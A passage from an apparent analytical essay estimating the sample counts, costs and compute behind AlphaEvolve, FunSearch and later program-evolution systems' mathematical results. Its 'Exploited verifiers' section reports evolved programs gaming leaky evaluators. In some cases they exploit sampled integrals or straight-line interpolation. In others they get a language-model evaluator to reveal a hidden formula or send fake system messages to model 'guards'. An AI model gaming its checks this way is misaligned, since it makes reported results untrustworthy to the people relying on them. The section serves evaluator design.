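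$$\text{inner candidates} = N \times \frac{B}{\tau}.$$

A program that takes 0.1 milliseconds per candidate tries a million candidates in 100 seconds, so 1,000 such programs try a billion. The table shows how the total for 1,000 programs depends on each program's time limit and the time per candidate.

| Time per inner candidate | Budget of 100 seconds | Budget of 1,000 seconds |
|---:|---:|---:|
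| 0.1 milliseconds | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| 10 milliseconds | 10 million | 100 million |
| 1 second | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Evaluator time | 28 CPU-hours | 278 CPU-hours |

All six searches use 1,000 samples, but the number of inner candidates ranges from 100,000 to 10 billion. Real problems vary this much too. One of the 67, about balancing loads on a ring-shaped network, requires checking 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 combinations to score one candidate. Scoring a set of points on a small grid can take far less computation.

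Both counts are needed to describe the size of the search. The 1,000 samples alone make it look tiny next to a conventional program that tries a billion random changes, although both check the same number of objects. The billion inner candidates leave out the model's rewriting of the search method, which happened up to 1,000 times. They also overstate the number of independent attempts, because most candidates differ only slightly from the one before.

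The winning program's 100 seconds are also a poor measure of the search. Each program starts from the best construction so far, so a broad search may find most of the improvement early on, and a later program may make only small corrections. Georgiev and colleagues write that the final result often comes from a sequence of specialized programs. The last one might be unable to find the record from a random start.

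They also point out that with a fixed time budget per program, total evaluator time is proportional to the number of model calls. Dividing the CPU-hours spent on a problem by that budget therefore gives a rough count of the samples. For example, a search that used 500 CPU-hours at 100 seconds per program would have evaluated 18,000 programs.

### The autocorrelation experiments

To measure how AlphaEvolve behaves under different settings, Georgiev and colleagues needed a problem that is quick to score. They chose one about adding random numbers. Take a probability distribution on an interval of length ½ and draw two numbers from it independently. Their sum lies in an interval of length 1, and some sums are more likely than others. The problem is to choose the distribution so that the highest peak in the distribution of the sum is as low as possible. Formally, it asks for the largest constant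 $C$ such that

$$\max_{-1/2\le t\le 1/2}\int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx \;\ge\; C\left(\int_{-1/4}^{1/4} f(x)\,dx\right)^2$$

for every non-negative function $f$. If all numbers in the interval are equally likely, the sum has a triangular distribution with a peak of 2. A better choice, $f(x) = 1/\sqrt{2x+1/2}$, lowers the peak to π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the best possible. Numerical searches had brought it down to 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032. No distribution can get below 1.28.

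An inner candidate here is a list of bar heights, since the search uses functions that are constant on short intervals. The researchers helped AlphaEvolve by telling it about a method that earlier mathematicians had used to adjust the bars.

The first set of experiments varied the number of parallel threads, with 100 runs using 2 threads, 40 using 5, 20 using 10 and 10 using 20. Each thread makes its own model calls, and the threads share their best constructions. Runs with 20 threads consistently beat the old bound much sooner than runs with 2, but they used more model calls in total. One likely reason for the extra calls is that when one of 20 threads finds an improvement, the other 19 are still working from an older construction.

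The number of samples a discovery takes therefore depends partly on how quickly the researchers want it. Suppose a run with 2 threads beats the bound in 10 hours and a run with 20 threads beats it in 2. The faster run makes the same discovery but uses 40 thread-hours instead of 20, and so about twice as many samples.

Each of the four groups used 200 threads in total (100 runs with 2 threads, 40 runs with 5, and so on). That would also allow a comparison between one run with 20 threads and the fastest of ten separate runs with 2 threads each. The separate runs can't share constructions, but only one of them has to succeed quickly. The researchers report averages over the runs, and these don't show which approach is better.

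### What a few dollars buys

The second set, 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with an expensive one, accounts for the twofold difference in calls mentioned earlier. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much per token read and 30 times as much per token written (a token is a short piece of text). Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the old bound was to use the cheap model across many runs, which cost a few dollars in total for model calls.

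The paper's text doesn't give the number of calls, but the cost allows a rough estimate. In 2025, a small model typically cost about 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written. If each call reads 10,000 to 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000, it costs 0.18 to 0.58 cents, so two to five dollars would buy about 350 to 2,800 calls. The number would be lower if the model wrote long passages of reasoning before its code. It's unclear whether the few dollars cover all 50 experiments or only as many as a user would need.

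This agrees well with the "thousands of LLM samples" in DeepMind's comparison table, though it may be a little lower. If each program tried a million inner candidates, the search would have tried 350 million to 2.8 billion lists of bar heights.

The cheap model's advantage depends on cheap evaluation, because twice as many samples take twice as much evaluator time. The next table assumes 2,000 calls to the cheap model or 1,000 to the expensive one, with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per call, and 4 cents per CPU-hour.

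| Time budget per program | Total cost, cheap model | Total cost, expensive model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 seconds | $6 | $40 |
| 1,000 seconds | $26 | $50 |
| 10,000 seconds | $226 | $150 |

Once evaluations take nearly three hours, the expensive model costs less overall, even on this easy problem. On harder problems, where the cheap model falls further behind, this would happen with shorter evaluations. But some experiments that used only the best models did worse than ones that occasionally used a cheaper model, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions added variety.

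### Which record to count to

A sample count also depends on which result counts as the discovery, and on a related problem the best result changed several times. The problem asks how closely the distribution of the sum can resemble a flat-topped box, where 1 would be a perfect match. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in what Georgiev and colleagues call a quick experiment. Two mathematicians, Christopher Boyer and Zane Kun Li, then independently reached 0.9016 with a gradient-based method. The DeepMind group ran AlphaEvolve again for longer. After a few hours, it also produced programs that used gradient-based methods, and after several more hours it reached 0.961 with a 50,000-step function.

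The quick experiment set a record in May 2025, but it would not have done so after Boyer and Li's paper. The number of samples needed to "beat the state of the art" on the same mathematical problem had by then increased by an unknown factor.

### Nikodym sets and the value of a hint

Nikodym sets are a much harder test for the cheap model. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a grid whose coordinates come from a finite number system with $q$ elements, so that lines wrap around the edges. Every point of the grid must have a line through it that lies entirely in the set, except possibly at that point. The whole grid qualifies, so the aim is to leave out as many points as possible.

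Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that works for many values of $q$, so they used what they call generalizer mode instead of search mode. In generalizer mode, a program has to build a set for each of many grid sizes, and its score is the average over all of them. Each sample produces only one construction per grid size, as with FunSearch's cap sets, with no hidden search through millions of candidates.

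The cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so we can't use the twofold ratio from the autocorrelation problem to predict how many cheap samples would replace a given number of expensive ones for these constructions. Even 20 times as many calls might have produced nothing comparable.

A hint about what was possible helped AlphaEvolve find smaller Nikodym sets. When $q$ is the square of a prime, known two-dimensional Nikodym sets leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's best sets left out only on the order of $q \log q$ points. The researchers then repeated the experiment, adding to the prompt that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, without explaining how to build it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and eventually found several that matched the known size.

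For $q$ = 101² = 10,201, the grid has about 104 million points. Ignoring constant factors, the sets found without the hint would omit about 94,000 points, and the known sets would omit about 1.03 million. The hint increased the number of omitted points roughly elevenfold at this size, and the factor grows with $q$.

The amount of search the hint replaced can't be measured in samples, because the experiment without the hint never reached the same result. The hint came from the known answer, so nobody could have given it for an open problem. An ambitious target in the prompt might have a similar effect even if nobody knows whether it is reachable, but the experiment doesn't test that.

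In a third experiment, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper that contains a complicated construction and asked for code that reproduces it. This took "a few hundred iterations", and the final program did slightly better than the paper on small primes. This is one of the few counts for a specific result, but it is for turning a published idea into working code, which should be easier than having the idea.

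Advice helped on other problems too. One was to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for any $d$, the running total of every $d$th term stays between −2 and 2. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before progress slowed. With advice to try sequences in which the term at position $nm$ is the product of the terms at $n$ and $m$, it reached 380 in the same amount of time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

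AlphaEvolve also searched for small sets of integers whose differences cover every number up to $n$. It beat the record only after the researchers gave it code for a classical family of such sets. A sample count for that record would leave out the human work of choosing the right starting point.

### Steps, hours and days

For other problems, Georgiev and colleagues give a variety of rough measures:

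| Problem | Result | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping thin triangles so that they cover little area | smaller area than a standard construction | 5 to 10 evolution steps, or 1 to 2 hours |
| Seven equal cylinders that all touch each other | matched a known arrangement | 2 hours |
| Spreading up to about 300 electric charges over a sphere | matched the best known energies | under an hour for fewer than 50 charges, about 10 hours for more |
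| Points in an 8×8×8 grid, no five on a sphere or plane | 23 points, previously 22 | thousands of search methods |
| Points in a 64×64 grid, no three forming an isosceles triangle | 112 points, previously 110 | a few days |
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 spheres, previously 592 | none given |

An evolution step is probably not the same as a sample. In the triangle problem, 5 to 10 steps took 1 to 2 hours, or about 12 minutes each. At 100 seconds per program, one thread could evaluate seven programs in that time, and 20 threads could evaluate more than 140. Five steps might therefore involve five samples or several hundred.

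Among the new records, the clearest count of programs is for the problem of placing as many points as possible on a grid with no five on a sphere. The researchers attribute the improvement to AlphaEvolve trying thousands of unusual search methods until one happened to work well. Using ordinary processors, they beat the old records by one point each for grids with sides of 7 to 10. The previous records came from a search designed for faster graphics chips, so the gain probably came from better search programs and not from testing more sets of points.

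Elapsed time does set an upper limit on the number of programs. Three days of continuous evaluation at 100 seconds per program allows about 5,200 programs with 2 threads and 52,000 with 20. If the isosceles triangle search used settings in this range, it found its 112-point set with at most a few tens of thousands of programs, and perhaps tens of billions of inner candidates. The true number of programs could be much lower if the threads spent a lot of time waiting for the model. This search also had advice about the likely symmetry of the best sets and where their points would lie.

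The shortest searches reflect the model's memory more than the difficulty of the problem. For several classical inequalities with known answers, AlphaEvolve produced the correct form of the solution immediately or within two iterations. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the model recognizing the problem from the scoring function. When they disguised a problem about prime numbers and asked only for a function that maximizes a hidden score, AlphaEvolve still recognized the right kind of function. Its final score of 0.938 was below the 0.993 that mathematicians had reached by the same approach.

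The arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions is one of AlphaEvolve's best-known results, but no number of samples, runs or hours has been published for it. These numbers can't be inferred from the scoring method either. A program proposes 593 directions, the evaluator places a sphere in each, and the score is the total overlap between spheres. Once the overlap is below about 10<sup>−20</sup>, a mathematical argument shows that an exact arrangement exists. An inner candidate is one set of 593 directions, and a program that adjusts them gradually could go through a huge number of sets in a single evaluation.

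Readers can check the constructions. Google DeepMind's *alphaevolve repository of problems* has a page for each of the 67 problems and notebooks for many of them. According to its description, each notebook contains the prompt, the checking code, the starting program and the final evolved programs. The description doesn't mention a log of discarded programs, and the repository doesn't include AlphaEvolve itself. Georgiev and colleagues expect others to be able to reproduce their results with "enough experiments", but they don't say how many.

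### Exploited verifiers

Some high scores came from errors in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". They call a verifier, the part of the evaluator that checks a construction, leaky if it sometimes accepts a wrong one. Runs that end this way still use samples, so any count of the samples used for a discovery should include them.

On the first problem the researchers tried, the evaluator estimated integrals by sampling a function at a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always eventually produced a very irregular one that looked far better at the sampled points than it really was. For later problems of this kind, they allowed only functions made of steps of fixed width.

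Another leak came from the geometry of a problem about large networks. The problem is to find the smallest possible share of triangles, given the share of possible connections that are present. The answer is a curve made of arcs that bulge upwards. Each evolved program supplied 100 example networks as points on a chart, and the evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. A straight line between two points on the same arc runs below the curve, so programs got a smaller area than the true minimum by spacing the points in the right way. The researchers noticed because the exact curve was already known. On an open problem, a score slightly better than the true optimum could be mistaken for a new record. They replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every network, and the search then converged to the correct answer.

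Evaluators that use language models can also be leaky. In one experiment, evolved programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap model that had been given the formula. The model was instructed to answer only simple questions, but the programs eventually found wordings that made it reveal the formula. In another experiment, cheap models played the guards in a logic puzzle worth $110. AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes, but the strategy earned only $83 on average because the guards misinterpreted the complicated questions. Later programs earned the full $110 by sending the guards a fake system message that instructed them to tell the truth.

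The logic puzzle also required model calls to score each program. Each evaluation covered 36 arrangements of guards and doors with two questions each, so it took 72 calls to the cheap model. A search with 1,000 samples would have added 72,000 calls.

Georgiev and colleagues don't say how many samples had been generated when any of these exploits appeared, only that they appeared "eventually" or "after a while". Even a rough count would be useful to anyone designing an evaluator. If one sample in 1,000 exploited a flaw, a search would have a 63 per cent chance of finding it within 1,000 samples and a 99 per cent chance within 5,000. Selection makes this worse because a program with an impossibly high score is likely to become a parent.

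The verifier's reliability matters even more in search mode. If a verifier wrongly accepts one random object in a billion, a few thousand samples that each produce a single object would probably not include one it wrongly accepts. A search with a billion inner candidates would have a 63 per cent chance of finding such an object even if it tried them at random, and evolved programs move towards whatever scores well. However, a stricter verifier can take longer to run. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the researchers compared a fast verifier that could make rounding errors with a slower one that used exact fractions, which lets a program try fewer inner candidates in the same 100 seconds.

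### Engineering results and encryption kernels

Even less has been published about the search effort behind AlphaEvolve's engineering results. Novikov and colleagues describe four but give no sample count for any of them: a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres, faster matrix-multiplication kernels (short routines that do heavily used calculations on a chip) for training language models, a simpler arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips, and faster code for the attention step in language models. Google runs these components constantly, so a small improvement could justify a very large search, and the value of a result is a poor guide to how many programs it took.

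Other teams have begun to report their own searches. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the hardware. Most of the researchers work at Google, and the AlphaEvolve team helped them set up the system. Fully homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, but it is extremely slow. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up three of the encryption's basic operations on TPUs, starting from code that experts had already optimized.

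| Operation | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bootstrapping (TFHE scheme) | 10 ms | 4 ms | 2.5× |
| Rotation (CKKS scheme) | 4.85 ms | 3.71 ms | 1.31× |
| Multiplication (CKKS scheme) | 6.34 ms | 5.36 ms | 1.18× |

The system had 10 controllers with 10 evaluators each, using 100 TPU chips in total, and found the improvements within 24 hours. That is at most 2,400 chip-hours, or 7,200 if each operation had its own 24-hour search. Gorantala and colleagues don't report how many programs it generated or scored. The operations take only milliseconds, so most of the evaluation time probably goes to compiling and testing the program. At one minute per program, 100 chips could evaluate 144,000 programs in a day, and at ten minutes, 14,400. These are upper limits, because 10 controllers may not have produced programs fast enough to keep every chip busy.

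Most of the gain in bootstrapping came from three changes. Processing eight steps of a loop together cut the time from 10 to 7.8 milliseconds, splitting a large array in two cut it to 6.3, and removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats cut it to about 3.5 (the final time for the whole operation is 4). As with the 15 mutations in the matrix multiplication program, we can't tell from the number of useful changes how many others the evaluators rejected.

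The 24 hours also exclude earlier attempts with other settings. The team first tried to optimize polynomial multiplication in isolation, which didn't make the whole operation any faster. In another early attempt, the tests didn't cover every entry in a lookup table with three inputs, and the evaluator rewarded programs that gave wrong answers for the untested entries. A table with three yes-or-no inputs has only eight entries, so the team could fix this by testing all of them. Exhaustive testing is usually impossible for the mathematical problems, where a function can take infinitely many values.

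## Circle packing and the counts published by other systems

DeepMind hasn't published how many programs AlphaEvolve generated for its record on packing 26 circles into a square. Other teams have since built systems that beat this record. One team reports using 150 programs, and two others report about 400 and 900 model calls, at a cost of $6 to $35. These teams already knew AlphaEvolve's score, so their counts show how much search is enough with that knowledge and are a weak guide to how much AlphaEvolve used.

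### Packing 26 circles

The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The circles can differ in size and can touch, but they can't overlap or cross the edges. If circle $i$ has centre $(x_i, y_i)$ and radius $r_i$, the problem is to maximize $\sum_i r_i$ subject to

$$r_i \le x_i \le 1-r_i,\qquad r_i \le y_i \le 1-r_i,\qquad \sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2}\ \ge\ r_i+r_j \ \text{ for } i\ne j.$$

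Five rows of five circles with radius 0.1 give a sum of radii of 2.5. A 26th circle with radius $0.1(\sqrt2-1)\approx 0.041$ fits in the gap between four of them, which raises the sum to 2.541. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, about 4 per cent more.

Scoring a packing takes only a few hundred comparisons, so researchers can test a system on this problem without expensive hardware. Standard software can also do much of the optimization. If the centres are fixed, finding the best radii is a linear program, which software solves quickly and exactly. A routine such as SLSQP can adjust the centres and radii together until it reaches a local optimum. An evolved program mostly has to choose good starting arrangements and decide when to try a new one.

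One evaluation can therefore include many attempts. The best program from CodeEvolve, a later system, makes 10 slightly randomized starting layouts and runs two optimization routines on each, for up to 20 local searches within a 60-second limit.

### What each search used

In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) present CodeEvolve and compare it with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) also reran ShinkaEvolve on a $20 budget. The table combines their figures with those from the original ShinkaEvolve run.

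| Search | Models | Budget | Runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | unpublished | unpublished | 2.63586 |
| ShinkaEvolve, original | several | 150 programs, about $12 | 1 | 2.63598 |
| ShinkaEvolve, $20 rerun | Gemini 2.5 family | 500 to 800 programs | 1 | 2.63598 |
| CodeEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B | about 900 calls to beat AlphaEvolve, about $6 | best run | 2.63598 |
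| CodeEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | about 400 calls to beat AlphaEvolve, about $35 | best run | 2.63597 |
| OpenEvolve, rerun | Qwen3-Coder-30B | matched to CodeEvolve | 3 | 2.62450 |
| ShinkaEvolve, second rerun | Qwen3-Coder-30B | matched to CodeEvolve | 3 | 2.61551 |

The 150 programs come from a single ShinkaEvolve run. *ShinkaEvolve* also reports circle-packing experiments that compare ways of choosing parents, choosing models and filtering out near-copies, so the team generated more than 150 programs for this problem in total.

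The count also leaves out some of the run's model calls. ShinkaEvolve compares each new program with earlier ones before running it. If two are very similar, it uses a language model to judge whether the difference is meaningful, and it rejects near-copies without evaluating them. It also requests a replacement when it can't apply an edit.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 ShinkaEvolve runs that made 4,442 model calls for 1,872 programs, or about 2.4 calls per program, while OpenEvolve made about 1.2. At ShinkaEvolve's rate, 150 programs would take about 360 calls. CodeEvolve made 400 calls with Gemini, so the two systems' totals are close even though the published numbers, 150 and 400, look very different.

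CodeEvolve counts calls only until the search passes AlphaEvolve's score, but the costs listed beside those counts seem to be for the complete runs. The Qwen search had 10 islands and 250 rounds, enough for about 2,500 programs, and cost $6.20. A similar search for 32 circles, with 100 rounds, cost $2.10. At these rates, the first 900 calls would have cost about $2.

These figures also come from CodeEvolve's best runs. Three runs with Qwen had an average score of 2.63576, slightly below AlphaEvolve's, so at least one failed to beat it. The published data for 32 circles give a better estimate of how many programs a success takes. Two of three runs beat AlphaEvolve's score, and the three evaluated 2,261 programs in total, or about 1,130 per success. Only about 57 per cent of those programs ran without failing, so counting only valid programs would give a figure little more than half as large.

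ShinkaEvolve did much worse in its second rerun. Its three runs with Qwen averaged 2.476, less than the 2.5 from a plain grid of 25 circles. The model was different from the original ones, and Assumpção's group set up all three systems as similarly as it could, which may have favored its own. The original count of 150 therefore applies to ShinkaEvolve with a particular set of models and prompt, and the same algorithm can fail even after generating many more programs.

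### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for this problem gives 2.635 as the best known result and suggests using circles of different sizes, with larger ones near the centre and some at the corners and edges. It also recommends SLSQP. The winning program follows much of this advice. It arranges the circles in a spiral, with some placed at the corners and edges, then improves the layout with SLSQP and simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse layout to escape a local optimum.

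Gideoni and colleagues measured the effect of the advice by running ShinkaEvolve three times with the default prompt and three times with a minimal one. All three default runs reached the original result, compared with one of the three minimal runs. If each run generated 500 to 800 programs, as in their other experiments, a success without the advice would take 1,500 to 2,400 programs on average. Six runs are too few to be confident about this, because even if the prompts were equally good, there would be a 20 per cent chance that the four successes included all three default runs.

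CodeEvolve starts with less help. Its initial program returns 26 circles of radius zero, so the model has to write the whole packing method. But the prompt gives AlphaEvolve's score to 16 decimal places, and the evaluator reports each program's score as a fraction of it, so the search has a precise target that is known to be reachable.

The Gemini 2.5 results probably did not depend on memory of AlphaEvolve's packing. Gideoni and colleagues note that the models' training data end in January 2025, four months before the AlphaEvolve white paper. Newer models could have memorized the packing, and memorization is also a risk for the 512-point cap set.

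### Simple methods with the same budget

A low count doesn't show that a system's evolutionary search is responsible for its discoveries. Gideoni and colleagues tested two simpler methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, with $20 of model calls per problem. Independent sampling generates programs separately with Gemini 2.5 Pro and keeps the best one. In sequential sampling, the model writes programs in batches, and the prompt for each new batch includes a random selection of earlier programs that ran. Neither method uses scores to choose which programs go into the prompt.

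| Method | Score for 26 circles | Matched or beat ShinkaEvolve | Matched or beat AlphaEvolve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent sampling | 2.632 | 4 of 9 problems | 2 of 9 |
| Sequential sampling | 2.63590 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598 | – | 3 of 9 |

The simple methods generated fewer programs than a reader might assume from the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $10 per million output tokens in 2025, so $20 buys 100 to 400 programs if each answer takes 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, including reasoning. ShinkaEvolve got 500 to 800 for the same money because it also used cheaper models and often wrote short edits instead of whole programs.

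Gideoni and colleagues also compared the methods at an equal number of programs, 50 per problem, on 10 programming-contest problems. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them. They suggest that ShinkaEvolve may lose efficiency by making small edits or by committing too early to a poor approach. The evidence against ShinkaEvolve is weaker on the mathematical problems, because they could run it only once on each.

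Other teams have found that evolution does help. Assumpção and colleagues tested CodeEvolve with Qwen, and the full system had the best single result on every mathematical problem they tried. A version that always started from the initial program did worse, and a simpler evolutionary version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system on 26 circles. Best-of-N also did worst in *ShinkaEvolve*, while always editing the highest-scoring program worked well at first but soon stopped improving. FunSearch without evolution had failed in a similar comparison.

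The difference in models may explain much of the disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro can write a complete packing program in one answer, so it may gain less from seeing improved programs than a smaller model does. The circle-packing results also agree more closely than the overall counts suggest. Independent sampling reached only 2.632, short of AlphaEvolve's record, while sequential sampling passed it. Some feedback therefore seems useful on this problem, but the model may not need carefully selected parent programs.

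The way people set up a problem can matter more than any of these methods. On one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions that were also easier to optimize. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. Most of the improvement came from the new formulation, so the number of programs needed to reach 0.3482 would be a misleading measure of the discovery's difficulty.

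### Where the programs go

Pelleriti and colleagues examined the searches to find out what the extra programs contribute. They collected 121 runs of 100 iterations each from OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two other open-source systems, GEPA and EvoX. The runs used five language models and covered six mathematical problems, including circle packing, and 10 programming-contest problems. The researchers kept every program, prompt and score, so they could go back to an earlier point in a search and try something else.

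A typical run produced about 100 programs, but most played no part in the final result. On the mathematical problems, the median lineage of the best program had six steps. In the median run, about 30 per cent of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

A language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types, and its labels exactly matched a human's on about three-quarters of a sample of 200. The most common type was a change to numerical settings, such as how quickly a search narrows down. Edits that added or removed a software library were much rarer, but their odds of improving the score were about 3.6 times those of other edits.

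Trying new values for a program's numerical settings doesn't require a language model. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and changed only these settings, using one model call to identify them and 24 evaluations to test different values. They chose the values by Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to decide what to test next. This improved 22 of the programs. The researchers compared the tuned versions of 15 of them with the best program from the complete run, and 13 were at least as good. On a problem about placing points to avoid small triangles, 100 iterations of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning a program from the same run reached 0.886.

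Tuning can't replace the whole search, because a model call must first write the program to be tuned. But it could replace many later calls, as ordinary software did in the cap set search by Zhai and colleagues. A sample count therefore depends on how a team divides the work between the model and other software.

Pelleriti and colleagues also sent the prompts behind 36 improvements again, 10 times each, to see how much luck each improvement had needed. The attempts almost never reproduced the original program, and the median score was 76 per cent of the original. The researchers regard the gains as broadly reproducible, but 76 per cent is far too low to set a record. In circle packing it would mean a score of about 2.0, worse than a plain grid. But attempts at one circle-packing improvement came very close to the original score, so the amount of luck needed varies a lot between improvements.

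### Training the model during the search

In the systems above, the language model stays the same throughout the search, and only the programs and prompts change. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover also train the model on the problem. After the evaluator scores some programs, a gradient update adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it is more likely to generate high-scoring programs.

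When a system trains its model during the search, even a low-scoring program can influence an update, whereas a discarded program has no effect on a frozen model. Samples from late in the search also come from a different model than early ones, so multiplying the number of samples by one fixed chance of success would be misleading.

Assumpção and colleagues compare ThetaEvolve's published scores with those of AlphaEvolve and CodeEvolve. ThetaEvolve used an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the CodeEvolve scores are for Qwen3-Coder, which has 30 billion. The two autocorrelation problems are the ones from the previous section about the distribution of a sum. One is to lower the distribution's peak, and the other is to make the distribution resemble a flat-topped box.

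| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ThetaEvolve | CodeEvolve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| Lowest peak (lower is better) | 1.50316 | 1.50313 | 1.51343 |
| Flat-topped box (higher is better) | 0.96102 | 0.94690 | 0.88110 |

On circle packing, ThetaEvolve matched the score of CodeEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which suggests that this packing is at or near the best possible. Training could have reduced the number of samples needed to find it, but the final score doesn't measure that. On the autocorrelation problems, ThetaEvolve did much better than CodeEvolve despite its smaller model.

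The gradient updates may have caused this advantage, but the two systems also use different prompts, search procedures and budgets. Isolating the effect of the updates requires running the same search with training and with a frozen model, then comparing how many programs each needs to reach the same score. The comparison should also include computing time, because training uses hardware time in addition to that spent writing and testing programs. Assumpção and colleagues relied on ThetaEvolve's published scores because they couldn't afford the hardware to rerun it.

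### Zarankiewicz numbers

Few problems have as many published counts as circle packing, but Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) also report their budget for a different problem in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*. The problem is to place as many 1s as possible in a grid so that no three rows and three columns have 1s at all nine of their crossings. The largest possible number of 1s is called a Zarankiewicz number. They used OpenEvolve on 51 grid sizes. For 44 of these, mathematicians knew only an upper limit.

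Each search had at least three phases of 100 iterations. The first used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the later ones replaced Sonnet with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. If the third phase improved the result without reaching the known upper limit, the researchers added more phases until progress stopped. A phase took about 10 minutes, and each grid size cost $15 to $30.

The starting program filled only a few cells and the search began with a record of zero, so neither contained part of the answer. The searches matched the upper limit for three of the 44 open sizes, which settled the exact maximum for each. For example, an 11×21 grid can hold at most 116 ones.

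Trying one grid size cost up to $30. All 44 open sizes together took at least 13,200 iterations and cost $660 to $1,320, or at least 4,400 iterations and $220 to $440 for each of the three numbers settled. The other 41 searches were also useful, because they produced what Bhan and colleagues believe are the first explicit lower bounds published for those sizes. Without earlier bounds to beat, it is hard to say how difficult those results were.

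The seven sizes with known answers are a better test. The searches found the best possible grid for four of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 25 to 84 per cent (Wilson's method), so some of the 41 new lower bounds are probably too low. The count also excludes the team's experiments before it settled on its schedule of models and phases.

### Estimating AlphaEvolve's counts from these systems

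For circle packing, later searches make it plausible that AlphaEvolve needed no more than the "thousands of LLM samples" listed in DeepMind's comparison table. Several systems scored slightly better than AlphaEvolve with hundreds of programs or about a thousand, and one of them used a small open model. Newer models and the published target probably both helped. A team that knows a score of 2.63586 is possible can keep changing its system until it reaches that score, then report only the successful run. AlphaEvolve's developers didn't know the score was possible, and they may have kept searching long after their best result to see whether it would improve.

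The logged runs also allow a rough estimate of the size of the matrix multiplication search, for which DeepMind published only the lineage of 15 mutations. In the mathematical runs that Pelleriti's group collected, about one program in 17 belonged to the final lineage. At that rate, 15 mutations would take about 250 programs. That estimate is probably too low, because the group's runs stopped after 100 iterations and improvements usually become rarer as a search continues.

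On harder problems, the later systems' budgets are a poor basis for estimating AlphaEvolve's. In the $20 experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, the three methods placed only 402 to 438 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. On the flat-topped box problem, CodeEvolve's budget allowed about 9,000 programs, and its search reached 0.881, below even the 0.8962 from AlphaEvolve's quick experiment. A larger budget, better prompts or a better search method could each explain AlphaEvolve's better results, so the number of programs it used can't be inferred from them.

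Estimating AlphaEvolve's budget from those of other systems can also give too high a figure, as it would have on the lowest-peak problem. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to beat the old bound of 1.50992 with a few dollars of calls to a cheap model. The best of the $20 searches reached 1.519 and CodeEvolve's $23 run reached 1.513, so neither beat the bound. AlphaEvolve had a hint from earlier research on the problem, which may explain part of the difference.

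## How much selection each discovery needed

The admissible set I(15,10) is the only discovery by FunSearch or AlphaEvolve with both a published sample count and a published success rate. For the others, at least one figure is an estimate or unknown. Based on the available figures, FunSearch took millions of samples per success and AlphaEvolve probably took thousands per run. AlphaEvolve may still have needed as much selection as FunSearch, because both systems select over many successive rounds and much of AlphaEvolve's trial and error happens inside the programs it scores.

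### The cases side by side

In this table, P marks a published figure and D a figure derived from published ones, usually with extra assumptions.

| Discovery | Samples per run | Success rate | Samples per success | Time per evaluation | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch: 512-point cap set | 1 million (D) | 4 of 140 (P) | 35 million (D) | 30 s at most (P) | up to 290,000 CPU-hours per success (D) |
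| FunSearch: I(15,10) | 2 million (P) | 2 of 5 (P) | 5 million (D) | 14 s at most, on average (D) | 19,200 CPU-hours and 1,800 GPU-hours per success (D) |
| FunSearch: I(12,7) | unknown | 3 of 5 (P) | unknown | 120 s at most (P) | unknown |
| FunSearch: 754 code words | unknown | unknown | unknown | 90 s at most (P) | unknown |
| FunSearch: bin packing | unknown | 10 of 10 (P) | unknown | 300 s at most (P) | unknown |
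| AlphaEvolve: 48 multiplications | 1,000 to 10,000 (D) | unknown | unknown | 100 hours feasible (P) | 1,000 to 1 million compute-hours per run (D) |
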